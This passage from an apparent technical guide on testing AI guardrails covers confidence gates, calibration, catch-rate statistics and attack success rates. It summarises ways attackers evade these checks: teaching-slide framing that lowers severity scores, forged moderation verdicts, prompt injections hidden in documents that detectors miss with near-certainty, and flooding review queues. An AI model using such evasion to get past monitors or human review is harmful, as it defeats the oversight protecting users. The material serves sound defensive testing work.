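The tester then labels both emails, because crossing the threshold can be right or wrong. If only the greeting changed, the guardrail's action should have stayed the same. If the change replaced a request to skip the phone call with a request to make it, a milder action is correct.

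#### Checking the finished set

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) defines a boundary input as one close to the theoretical decision boundary, and measures quality by distance from that boundary. Human assessors also judge the generated inputs. Both checks are useful for emails, because edits may bring the score to exactly 0.70 but leave a message that no fraudster would send.

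The band may be almost empty. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. At that rate, only about 20 cases in a pool of 10,000 would have any other score, and few of those would be near 0.70.

The tester can still look for cases on which such a guardrail is unstable. When it reasoned twice about the same input, its verdicts differed for 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The tester can send each case several times and use those with mixed verdicts in place of a band. This also works for a guardrail that reveals only its action.

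### Distance from several thresholds at once

A single band isn't enough if the routed action depends on several numbers. In TypeSafe's recipe, Jev gives a probability for each of four hazards and a severity score from 0 to 3. The review threshold of 0.35 applies to every hazard, and the block threshold of 0.70 applies to jailbreaks and harmful requests. A severity of 2.0 or more turns a review into a block.

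Li and colleagues combine these numbers into one margin:

margin = the larger of (p − 0.70) and (s − 2.0)

Here p is the highest hazard probability and s is the severity. A request with p = 0.75 and s = 1.5 has a margin of 0.05, which would rise to 0.90 if its severity were 2.9. The researchers treat a small or negative margin as a sign that a request is close to passing.

The formula mixes two scales. A probability can exceed its threshold of 0.70 by at most 0.30, while a severity can exceed its threshold of 2.0 by as much as 1.0, so any margin above 0.30 must come from severity. Equal distances also mean different things on the two scales, since 0.2 above the threshold is a fifth of a level for severity but two-thirds of the way from the threshold to certainty for probability.

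The margin can also be misleading because, under the routing policy, severity matters only after a hazard probability has triggered a review. A request with p = 0.36 and s = 3.0 is blocked with a margin of 1.0, the largest possible. But if p falls by 0.02, nothing triggers a review and the request passes. The margin would place this request in the far group, although it is about as close to passing as a blocked request can be.

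A safer method is to record the distance to each threshold separately and note the smallest change in any one number that would change the action. To compare numbers on different scales, the tester can divide each distance by that number's standard deviation across repeated runs. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.02 for the probability and 0.10 for the severity, a probability 0.04 above its threshold and a severity 0.20 above its threshold are both two standard deviations away.

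### A near group that was farther away

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether harmless padding works better on requests near the block threshold than on those far from it. Their main source of requests, the public test set JailbreakBench, had too few near the threshold. Of the 79 requests that Jev blocked, only 5 had a margin within 0.2 of the threshold.

They therefore took the near group from another public set, XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are short and blunt, and the far group from JailbreakBench, whose requests describe concrete procedures. When they checked the margins after the experiment, the near group was farther from the threshold than the far group. On Jev, the mean margin was 0.87 for the near group and 0.71 for the far group, and the medians were 0.98 and 0.79. Two of the GLM models showed the same reversal.

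According to the researchers, these systems rate a blunt request just as clearly harmful as a detailed one. Both groups were therefore far from the threshold, so the padding test was inconclusive. The researchers had chosen the near group by the style of its requests, and scoring both groups before adding the padding would have exposed the mistake.

The shortage of blocked requests near the threshold also affects the automated search, which started from the 50 closest to the threshold. Only 5 of Jev's 79 blocked requests were within 0.2 of the threshold, so at least 45 of those 50 were farther away. Jev's low failure rate in that search, 5 out of 50, is therefore weak evidence about requests that start near the threshold.

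The researchers write that finding requests near the threshold would require knowing in advance how Jev scores them. A tester could learn this by scoring a larger pool. If Jev blocks 79% of harmful requests and 5 in every 79 blocked requests are near the threshold, a tester needs about 2,000 harmful requests to get 100 near ones. Scoring them all once would cost about four US cents at Jev's listed price, assuming 500 tokens per call. Collecting 2,000 distinct harmful requests would take far more work, so it may be easier to collect fewer and edit them to move their scores towards the threshold.

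## Testing rules that send uncertain cases to a person

A confidence gate sends a guardrail's decision to a human reviewer when the guardrail's confidence in it is low. The company could use one for its supplier emails, so that someone in accounts reads any email that would otherwise pass with a confidence below 0.80. The gate helps only when wrong decisions come with low confidence. A person would read a fraudulent email passed at 0.70, but one passed at 0.99 would go straight to the assistant.

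If the confidence comes from the same score as the decision, the gate is just another threshold on that score. The confidence in a pass is 1 minus the email's score, so a gate at 0.80 has the same effect as lowering the company's review threshold to 0.20. That change sends 12 of the 20 missed frauds to review (60%), along with 100 of the 920 harmless emails that passed (11%). The other 8 frauds still pass because their confidence is above 0.80.

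Testers need both percentages. A gate that picked emails at random would send the same share of fraudulent and honest emails to review, so the gap between 60% and 11% shows that the confidence score is useful.

### Three numbers called confidence

A *computed probability* comes from the model's internal outputs. For a language model trained as a classifier, the software reads the raw outputs for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and scales them to add up to 1. Some products then convert the probability into a separate confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, Jev's confidence is (n × p − 1) / (n − 1), where n is the number of options and p is the largest probability. The same confidence threshold is therefore stricter for questions with fewer options. A threshold of 0.70 requires a probability of 0.85 with two options but only 0.76 with five.

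A *written number* is text the model generates as part of its answer, such as "confidence: 0.85". Li and colleagues had to use written numbers for the five general models because the service that relayed their calls didn't return computed probabilities. They consider a written number weaker evidence of a model's confidence, and they measured confident escapes only on Jev.

Measuring uncertainty by *distance from the threshold* can give a very different result from either of the other measures. With a threshold of 0.004, an email that scores 0.003 passes with a computed confidence of 0.997, yet it is only 0.001 from being stopped. A test report should therefore state which measure the gate uses.

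### Calibration and what an average hides

A guardrail is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Among emails that score about 0.30, about 30% should be fraudulent. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts cases into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the actual share of harmful cases, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

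ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band / all cases) × |average score − share harmful|

The table uses invented counts for 1,000 emails.

| Score | Emails | Average score | Fraudulent | Share fraudulent | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.20 | 900 | 0.01 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 to below 0.80 | 60 | 0.50 | 27 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 and above | 40 | 0.95 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

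The ECE is low, at 0.014, even though the guardrail passes 18 of the 81 fraudulent emails with a confidence of about 0.99. Those 18 barely affect the average because they share the lowest band with 882 honest emails. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves that confidently missed attacks can add no more to the ECE than their share of all the cases, which is 0.018 here. If the company added 9,000 honest emails to the test, that limit would fall to 0.0018, although the guardrail would still pass the same 18 frauds.

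Even with perfect calibration, fraudulent emails can get through without review. If 1 in 100 emails that score 0.01 is fraudulent, the score is accurate, but a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person will still let that email through. Fraudsters will also try to write more emails that score 0.01, and the calibration measured on past emails won't hold for those.

#### Early measurements on guardrail models

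*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured ECE for nine guardrail models on 12 public datasets. It used a common variant of the formula that compares a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. Even the lowest average errors were high, at 14.4% for user requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for model answers (MD-Judge). Most of the models were overconfident. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for instance, were more than 90% confident in most of their answers.

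On requests disguised by jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that its predictions may be unreliable in deployment. But if the F1 score is for the harmful class, as is usual, the error rate is at most about 13%. Overconfidence could then explain at most 13 of the 35 points, and the rest would have to come from correct answers given with too little confidence. ECE alone doesn't distinguish overconfidence, which lets wrong decisions skip human review, from underconfidence, which sends correct decisions to reviewers unnecessarily.

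Recalibrating the models helped only partly. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant, lowered Llama Guard's average error on requests from 28.5% to 26.3% and left Llama Guard 3's at 16.1%. A method that corrects for the model's answer to an empty input helped several models but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so if the company always reviews the least confident 10% of decisions, it will review the same emails with or without it.

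### Attacks missed with near-certainty

Those nine models are now old, and ECE pools harmful and harmless cases. Biswas instead looked at how confident a guardrail is on the attacks it misses. He tested three small prompt-injection classifiers: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2.

Biswas set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged about 1% of 399 harmless prompts. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. He then kept them fixed while the attacks changed, as a company does when it sets a threshold once and attackers later adopt new methods. The table shows the share of attacks the detectors missed.

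| Attacks | Number | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, from the dataset used to set the thresholds | 263 | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams or misinformation planted in documents | 60 | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions in documents that hijack the model's output | 150 | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 396 | 14% | 1% | 8% |

The miss rates range from 1% to 97%, but in all 11 combinations with at least ten misses, the detector's average confidence that the missed attacks were safe was 0.99 or higher.

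Much of this follows from the low thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges. An input passes ProtectAI-v2 only if it scores below 0.028, so the confidence in any pass is above 0.972, and a gate set at 0.70 could never send a passed input to review. The scores of all the attacks, including those the detectors caught, are better evidence. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the 150 hijacking instructions an average score of about 0.003, so at most one can have scored 0.5 or more. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would have missed nearly all of them with equally high confidence.

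The study also includes a real example of the averaging problem. On the planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone, which means the attacks scored about 0.09 on average. The overall ECE was low because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. A detector that scored every input as zero would have had an ECE of 0.072.

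The attack-only figure is more useful as a measure of how low the attacks score, because it isn't a calibration error in the usual sense. A useless detector that gave every input a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated on this dataset, yet its attack-only error would be 0.93.

#### Why the misses were confident

The hijacking instructions ask for things like a translation or an answer in emoji, so their wording is harmless. ProtectAI-v2 gave such instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. A near-zero score may therefore mean only that the detector recognised no attack. Testers should include harmlessly worded attacks in ordinary documents, because those are the most likely to skip review.

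Biswas ran the document attacks against two small open models, and about 40% succeeded. The attacks that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed succeeded about as often as those they had caught.

Biswas also tested a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking whether each input contained an injection and using the model's computed probability of answering "yes" as the score. At its fixed threshold, Qwen missed 81% of the hijacking instructions, again with near-certain scores. But it scored a random hijacking instruction above a random harmless document 91% of the time, compared with 42% for ProtectAI-v2. A lower threshold could catch many of the attacks Qwen missed with a tolerable number of false alarms, but this wouldn't work for ProtectAI-v2, which tended to score harmless documents higher than attacks. When Biswas reset the three detectors' thresholds to allow 1% false alarms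 on the harmless documents, they missed 96% to 100% of the hijacking instructions.

He concludes that a confidence gate would help least where it is needed most. He didn't run one, and his documents came from a single collection, with every instruction at the end. The guardrails may also do better on other kinds of attack. But the results are enough to reject the assumption that a guardrail will have low confidence when it misses an attack, and the altered-guidelines study supports the same conclusion for most of its models.

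### Measuring how often an attack gets past the gate

To test a gate directly, the tester attacks cases that the guardrail normally catches and records the confidence of each new decision. Li and colleagues define the gate-bypass rate as the share of normally caught harmful cases that the guardrail routes to a less strict action under attack, with confidence still at 0.7 or higher.

They measured it once, with their strongest attack on Jev, the one that asks for a general explanation for a teaching slide:

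- Jev flagged 79 requests without the attack.
- The attack loosened the routed action on 19 of them.
- Of those 19, 12 dropped from block to review and 7 passed.
- All 7 that passed had low confidence, so the gate would have sent them to a person.
- Only one of the 19 kept a confidence of at least 0.7, and it had dropped from block to review.

The gate-bypass rate is therefore 1 in 79, or 1.3%, and no request got through without a person seeing it. This is encouraging for Jev but provides very little evidence about gates in general. Even if a third of successful attacks left confidence high, a sample of seven successful attacks would include none of that kind about 6% of the time.

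The choice of attack may also have made the gate more effective. The attack aims to lower Jev's severity estimate, and the gate used Jev's confidence in that same estimate. Pushing the estimate down may spread the probability over several severity levels, which lowers the confidence. An attack that changed a different answer might leave that confidence high. The study doesn't report a gate-bypass rate for the forged moderation verdicts, which got far more phishing emails past Jev.

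The gate-bypass rate also doesn't show how often the gate sends harmless requests to review. If Jev had low confidence in half of all harmless requests, catching the seven would be much less impressive. For each attack, a tester should report how many cases passed, how many of those the gate sent to review, and what share of the harmless requests that passed it sent to review at the same setting.

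### Choosing the escalation threshold

The escalation threshold is the confidence below which a case goes to a person. One way to choose it is to start from how much people can review. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* for an AI agent that plans a search, reads web pages and writes a report. A guardrail checks the user's question, the plan, each source and the finished report, and asks a person to confirm any low-confidence decision.

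The researchers ran 828 test queries three times and examined the distribution of confidence scores. They chose thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which roughly matched the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles on ambiguous or error-prone cases. The software normally uses the lowest threshold and switches to a higher one after warning signs, such as problems that grow more severe from one stage to the next. They aimed to keep human review at around 10%.

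The guardrail triggered human review 45 to 94 times per 828 queries (5.4% to 11.4%), depending on which of five models ran the agent. But the same paper states that around 21% of the data triggered human review, and doesn't explain the difference. Anyone using the paper to plan staffing would need to know which figure is right.

Reviewers disagreed with the guardrail only once or twice per run. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the guardrail is usually right even when its confidence is low. If so, the gate sends reviewers the wrong cases, because they corrected almost nothing. Reviewers may also have agreed too readily, since their task in the software is to confirm a decision the guardrail has already made.

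At the input stage, the guardrail missed 33% to 45% of the harmful queries and sent only 2 to 8 queries per run to a person. Unless the set contained very few harmful queries, the guardrail's confidence must have been above the threshold for most of those misses. Setting the threshold at a percentile determines how many cases people review, but doesn't ensure that those are the cases the guardrail gets wrong.

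Coarse confidence scores make it hard to control even how many cases go to a person. In a log printed in the paper, six of 14 decisions have a confidence of exactly 0.80. A threshold of 0.80 would send four of the 14 to a person, and raising it to 0.81 would send ten.

A better method is to try several thresholds on labelled attacks and harmless cases, then choose the one that sends the most missed attacks to review within the reviewers' available hours. For the supplier emails, the tester would compare the counts at a threshold of 0.80 (12 missed frauds and 100 honest emails) with the counts at other thresholds.

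Checking a random sample of confident passes is a poor way to find the remaining frauds when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 emails are adversarial, about 8,100 emails pass with a confidence above 0.80, and 8 of them are frauds. A reviewer who read 100 of those 8,100 emails at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding a fraud. Using synthetic attacks to find such misses takes much less effort.

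### When harmless traffic fills the queue

A gate can also fail by sending people more harmless cases than they can read. Suppose a company receives 2,000 harmless messages a day and a person checks every one that the guardrail stops. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a review took 53 to 57 seconds on average. At 55 seconds each, a reviewer working six hours a day can check about 390 messages.

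| Honest messages stopped | Reviews per day | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 180 | 2.8 |
| 12% | 240 | 3.7 |
| 19% | 380 | 5.8 |
| 27% | 540 | 8.3 |
| 31% | 620 | 9.5 |

Li and colleagues' flooding test raised the GLM models' false alarm rates from 9–12% to 19–31%. One reviewer could keep up with the normal load but might not keep up with the larger one. Jev stopped 27% even without an attack. At that rate, the queue would grow by about 150 messages a day, and after five days the reviewer would be almost two days behind.

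These rates are probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the test's harmless requests were written to resemble harmful ones. But 55 seconds is optimistic for a supplier email if the reviewer has to phone the supplier. At five minutes per review, one person could handle only 72 a day.

An attacker usually can't add a sentence to other people's messages but can send extra harmless ones. If the guardrail normally stops 12% of honest messages, the reviewer has time to review about 150 more a day. If 31% of the attacker's messages are stopped, the attacker must send about 480 a day to use up that time. An attacker who already knows which messages get stopped needs to send only about 150.

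The queue can also fill without an attacker. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the dataset that Biswas used to set its threshold, but 40% of the harmless documents. A company screening 2,000 harmless documents a day at that threshold would expect 20 reviews a day but get about 800. The company should therefore measure the review rate on a sample of any new kind of input before applying a gate to it.

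The tester should also find out what the software does when the queue is full. A simple test is to fill a copy of the queue with harmless messages and then submit a fraudulent email that the guardrail would normally send to review. If the software releases unread emails after a time limit, an attacker can flood the queue to get a fraud through, but holding the emails until someone reads them makes honest suppliers wait longer.

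## Measuring the catch rate

A catch rate from a test is an estimate. The 80% in the supplier example describes 100 emails that a tester wrote, but the company wants to know what share of future fraudulent emails will be caught. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should first state what they are estimating: what counts as success, which attacks the test cases represent, and what the attacker may do. Without this, comparing test results can be as meaningless as comparing one drug's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate, and a larger sample won't help.

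### The procedure

1. Write down which outcomes count as caught.
2. Set the thresholds on cases that won't appear in the test.
3. Run the harmful and harmless cases with no attack added.
4. Run the same harmful cases with each attack added.
5. Resend unaltered cases to find out how often the action changes without an attack.
6. Report each attack family separately, with case counts, intervals and the false alarm rate.

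The main choice in step 1 is whether to count an attempt sent for review as caught. Li and colleagues do, so they recorded 7 successes for their teaching-slide attack on Jev. If they had counted only blocked attempts as caught, the same run would have had between 12 and 19 successes.

Counting frauds sent to review as caught assumes that reviewers decide correctly. If they wrongly release one in five of the 30 frauds sent to them, the company stops 74 of the 100 frauds, not 80. The tester can report both figures, one for the guardrail alone and one for the guardrail and reviewers together.

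The definition also has to cover cases where the guardrail gives no verdict. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The software rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens without checking it, which affected 2.1% of production prompts. Under a "not passed" definition, a fraudulent message padded beyond that limit counts as caught, and an equally long honest message counts as a false alarm. If the software lets messages through when the guardrail times out, every timeout on a fraudulent message counts as a miss.

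Test messages also need careful labels, because the labels affect the measured false alarm rate. Pal and colleagues tested 180 mixed messages, each combining a permitted request with a forbidden one, and the guardrail blocked 92% of them. With the same guardrail decisions, the false alarm rate for the whole test is 3.6% if the correct answer to these messages is to block them and 17.1% if it is to allow them.

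Step 6 matters because a pooled rate depends on how many cases of each kind the tester included. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested a small guardrail on three attack families. At its default threshold, it caught all 60 prompts with a noisy suffix, all 100 encoded prompts, and none of the 60 prompts that hid the request in a harmless-looking structure. The pooled catch rate would be 73%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the three families.

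### Catch rate and attack success rate

The catch rate under attack covers all the attacked cases, while the attack success rate covers only those that the guardrail caught before the attack. This formula links them:

catch rate under attack = c × (1 − a) + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the clean catch rate, a is the attack success rate, and r is the share of previously missed cases that the guardrail catches once the attack is added.

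For Jev and the combined forgery in the phishing test, the original catch rate c is 0.62 and the attack success rate a is 0.29. If Jev caught none of the emails it had originally missed, r is 0 and the catch rate under attack is 0.62 × 0.71, or about 0.44. If the forgery had led Jev to flag 5 of the 38 emails it originally missed, the catch rate under attack would be about 0.49, but the attack success rate would still be 0.29.

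Attacks sometimes make a guardrail catch cases it would otherwise miss. The training-example sentence made Prompt Guard 2 flag every planted instruction, so its attack success rate was zero. That figure alone does not show that Prompt Guard 2 caught about a third of all cases only because of the attack.

A guardrail that offers little protection can still have a low attack success rate. For example, if a guardrail catches 10 of 100 frauds and misses one of those 10 under attack, its attack success rate is 10%, but it stops only 9 of the 100 frauds. Testers should therefore report the clean catch rate, the attack success rate and the catch rate under attack together.

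### Intervals for small tests

Suppose a guardrail catches 90 of 100 adversarial emails. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 84.1% to 95.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow.

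They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a guardrail catches 90 of 100 adversarial inputs, the 95% Wilson interval for its catch rate runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. The true catch rate could therefore easily be 85%, which would mean a miss rate of 15% rather than the 10% observed in the test.

The usual interval fails when the test finds no misses, because its width shrinks to zero. A quick alternative is the rule of three. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives m ≈ 3/n. With no misses in 100 cases, the miss rate could still be about 3%.

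Li and colleagues used the bootstrap, so their intervals for attacks with no successes run from 0 to 0, because resampling a list of failures can only produce more failures. Jev had flagged 79 harmful requests, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 4% on the success rate of each forgery that never succeeded.

The false alarm rate needs an interval too. The clinical-records gate raised 5 false alarms in 117 records, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 9.6%. The sample was therefore too small to show whether the gate met its 4% target.

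### Ten variants aren't ten cases

These formulas assume independent cases. If a tester writes 100 seed emails and makes ten variants of each, the test has 1,000 emails, but a guardrail that recognises one variant will probably recognise its siblings. The number of independent cases that would give the same precision is roughly:

effective cases = total cases / (1 + (variants per seed − 1) × correlation)

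Suppose a test uses 1,000 emails, made up of 10 variants of each of 100 seeds. If results for variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182. At a catch rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 1,000 independent emails. If variants of the same seed always got the same result, the effective sample size would be only 100.

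*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a comparable real example, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 items were treated as independent, but 1.62 points when the versions of each question were grouped together. The 2,500 items therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. For one reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

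A simple remedy is to resample whole seeds, keeping each seed's variants together, and measure how much the catch rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for paraphrased questions. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculations. But Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for grouping were unreliable in small tests, so adding seeds is better than adding variants.

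Repeated runs of the same email also form a group. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. A tester who sends 100 emails five times each would therefore calculate it from 100 averages, not 500 separate results.

### When the action changes without an attack

Li and colleagues measured how stable each system was by resending 200 unaltered cases per task twice and comparing the new routed actions with the originals.

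| System | Flip rate, chatbot requests | Flip rate, phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0.0% |

The flip rate is the relevant measure of noise for a catch rate. Jev's severity score changed on 75% of repeats, but the routing policy only checks whether severity has reached 2.0, so changes that don't cross that threshold don't affect the catch rate.

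The researchers conclude that an attack success rate of 5% means nothing for a system with a flip rate of 8%, while for Jev the same 5% would be due entirely to the attack. The warning is sensible, but the two rates measure different things. The flip rate includes harmless cases, changes from pass to review, and changes between review and block. The attack success rate counts only harmful cases that go from caught to pass. A system could therefore have a flip rate of 8% and almost never release a harmful case on a repeat.

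A better control is to resend the caught harmful cases without the attack and count how many pass. Suppose the guardrail caught 80 frauds on the clean run. When resent, 4 pass without the attack and 8 pass with it. The attack success rate is 10%, but only about 5 points of that are due to the attack. A difference that small is also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a tester needs about 435 cases in each condition if the two conditions use separate cases.

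Some of the 4 passes come from how the tester selected the cases. An email that the guardrail catches half the time has an even chance of being counted as caught on the clean run, and then an even chance of passing on the next run. Testers can remove some of these unstable cases by doing several clean runs and using the majority action as the clean decision. Running the attacked and unaltered versions in the same session also helps, because a vendor's update between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the attack. Li and colleagues fixed the version of every system for this reason.

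Repeating the test on the same emails reduces the noise, but usually not by much. If a guardrail catches 80% of fraudulent emails and its verdict changes on 5% of repeats, even unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by only about 8%. Doubling the number of independent emails would cut it by 29%.

Some models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to get steadier results unless the guardrail will run at the lower setting. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero makes each answer repeatable but triples the variation between questions, because the model gets each question either always right or always wrong.

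### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

A guardrail that stops 98% of single attempts may therefore let a persistent attacker through about two times in three.

Independence often fails because some emails are much more likely to pass than others. In all four rows below, the average chance of passing is 2% per attempt.

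| Chance of passing on each attempt | Share of emails that pass at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% for every email | 64% |
| 4% for half of them, zero for the rest | 44% |
| 20% for one in ten, zero for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for one in 50, zero for the rest | 2% |

The guardrail in the last row always gives the same answer to the same email, so resending a stopped email never gets it through. For a given average catch rate, differences in how often individual emails are caught can only lower the share that eventually gets through, so plain resending can get at most 64% of emails through.

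Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether a language model would answer 100 harmful prompts. Raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate for a single attempt until the highest settings, but it considerably changed how much the chance of success varied between prompts. Two temperature settings with the same single-attempt success rate can therefore have very different success rates over many attempts.

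An attacker who learns from each answer can exceed 64%, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. The automated search against Jev allowed up to eight queries per request. Successful searches took a median of four queries when the attacker could see Jev's probabilities and six when the attacker could see only the routed action. The success rate of 5 in 50 requests allows up to eight attempts per request, so it isn't comparable with the 9% for a single attempt with a fixed sentence.

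Limiting the number of attempts helps the defender. If the company blocks a sender after three stopped emails, the 64% falls to about 6%, unless the fraudster can keep creating new addresses. The report should state how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could change the message between them.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the attacks

Reflex-Guard illustrates the risk of picking a threshold from test results. The guardrail converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to compute a probability of harm. Ahmed and colleagues used validation data to set the default threshold at 0.25. At that setting, the guardrail missed all 60 structured attacks.

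They then tried lower thresholds on the same 60 attacks. The catch rate was 33% at 0.06, 58% at 0.05, 75% at 0.04 and 100% at 0.03. They recommend 0.03 for this kind of attack and report that none of 2,000 harmless prompts reached it. But they didn't test the new threshold on fresh attacks or fresh harmless prompts.

For new attacks of the same kind, the 100% catch rate may be only slightly too high. If a threshold catches all 60 known cases, a new case from the same source has a 1 in 61 chance of scoring below all of them. It would be a bigger mistake to treat the 100% as evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The result at 0.25 is more relevant to those, because the researchers hadn't adjusted that threshold for the structured attacks. The guardrail caught none of the structured attacks at 0.25.

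The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that most of the structured attacks scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. It gives 0.027 as the highest harmless score, yet reports that 4.8% of the prompts flagged at a threshold of 0.25 were harmless. These last two figures can't both be right if they describe the same harmless prompts, so the claim of no false alarms at 0.03 needs checking.

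Ahmed and colleagues suggest using 0.03 only for prompts with signs of a structured attack, such as a stated research or teaching purpose. Honest researchers and teachers write such prompts too, so the relevant false alarm rate is the one on their requests, which a general set of harmless prompts may not reveal.

Choosing the best of many versions of a guardrail also inflates its measured catch rate. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts for a guardrail on 100 attacks, and each prompt has a true catch rate of 80%. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will appear to catch about 87%. The developer should quote the chosen prompt's catch rate on a new set of attacks.

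Pal and colleagues revised the guardrail's list of permitted requests after studying its errors on half of their test messages, then measured the revised version on the other half. It wrongly allowed 4.8% of the messages it should have blocked, close to the 4.7% they got without splitting the data. This suggests that the improvement wasn't just a fit to the errors they had studied. However, many of the messages came from templates, and if variants of one template appeared in both halves, the check would be easier than a test on new attacks. In production, Uber keeps such variants on the same side of the split.

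Without separate data for tuning, a threshold fixed in advance is safer than one tuned on the test data. Li and colleagues kept 0.5 for phishing because their only clean cases were the ones they used to calculate their reported rates. Spivey and Huang decided before their test to use the strictest setting that met their targets for both catches and false alarms. Setting the rule in advance prevents researchers from choosing a threshold to make the results look better, but the chosen setting still has to be tested on fresh records.

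### False alarms and rare attacks

Reporting a catch rate without a false alarm rate can make a worse guardrail look better. Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their guardrail's list of permitted ones. The catch rate rose from 95.3% to 98.0%, but the false alarm rate rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. On their test messages, the guardrail caught 27 more requests that should be blocked and wrongly blocked 46 more harmless ones.

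That tradeoff is much worse in ordinary traffic, where harmful messages are rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, catching one more harmful message would mean blocking about 1,700 more harmless ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail that looks excellent in a test. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, the catch rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 1%. The table shows what happens to 100,000 messages.

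| | Attacks | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 99,900 |
| Stopped | 90 | 999 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 |

The guardrail stops 1,089 messages, of which 90 are attacks, so only about 8% of alerts are real. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99% of alerts would be real with exactly the same guardrail. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

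Here b is the share of messages that are attacks, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. For half the alerts to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Precision, which many papers report, is the share of alerts that are real, so it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Reflex-Guard's precision of 95.2% comes from a test in which more than half of the prompts were harmful. If the 2,000 harmless test prompts produced that figure, the false alarm rate was about 6%. At that rate, with one attack per 1,000 messages, only about 1.5% of alerts would be real.

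Pal and colleagues point out that the share of live messages a guardrail stops doesn't measure its errors either. In the example above, the guardrail stops 1.09% of messages. If it missed every attack, it would still stop 1.00%, and few people would notice the difference on a dashboard. To estimate errors in live traffic, Uber has a stronger model judge messages without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

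A test needs many more harmless cases than most testers collect. Jev stopped none of the 100 harmless emails in the phishing test, but by the rule of three, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it catches 90% of attacks and one email in 1,000 is an attack, the share of its alerts that are real attacks could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent harmless emails with no false alarms.

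## Comparing catch rates across systems

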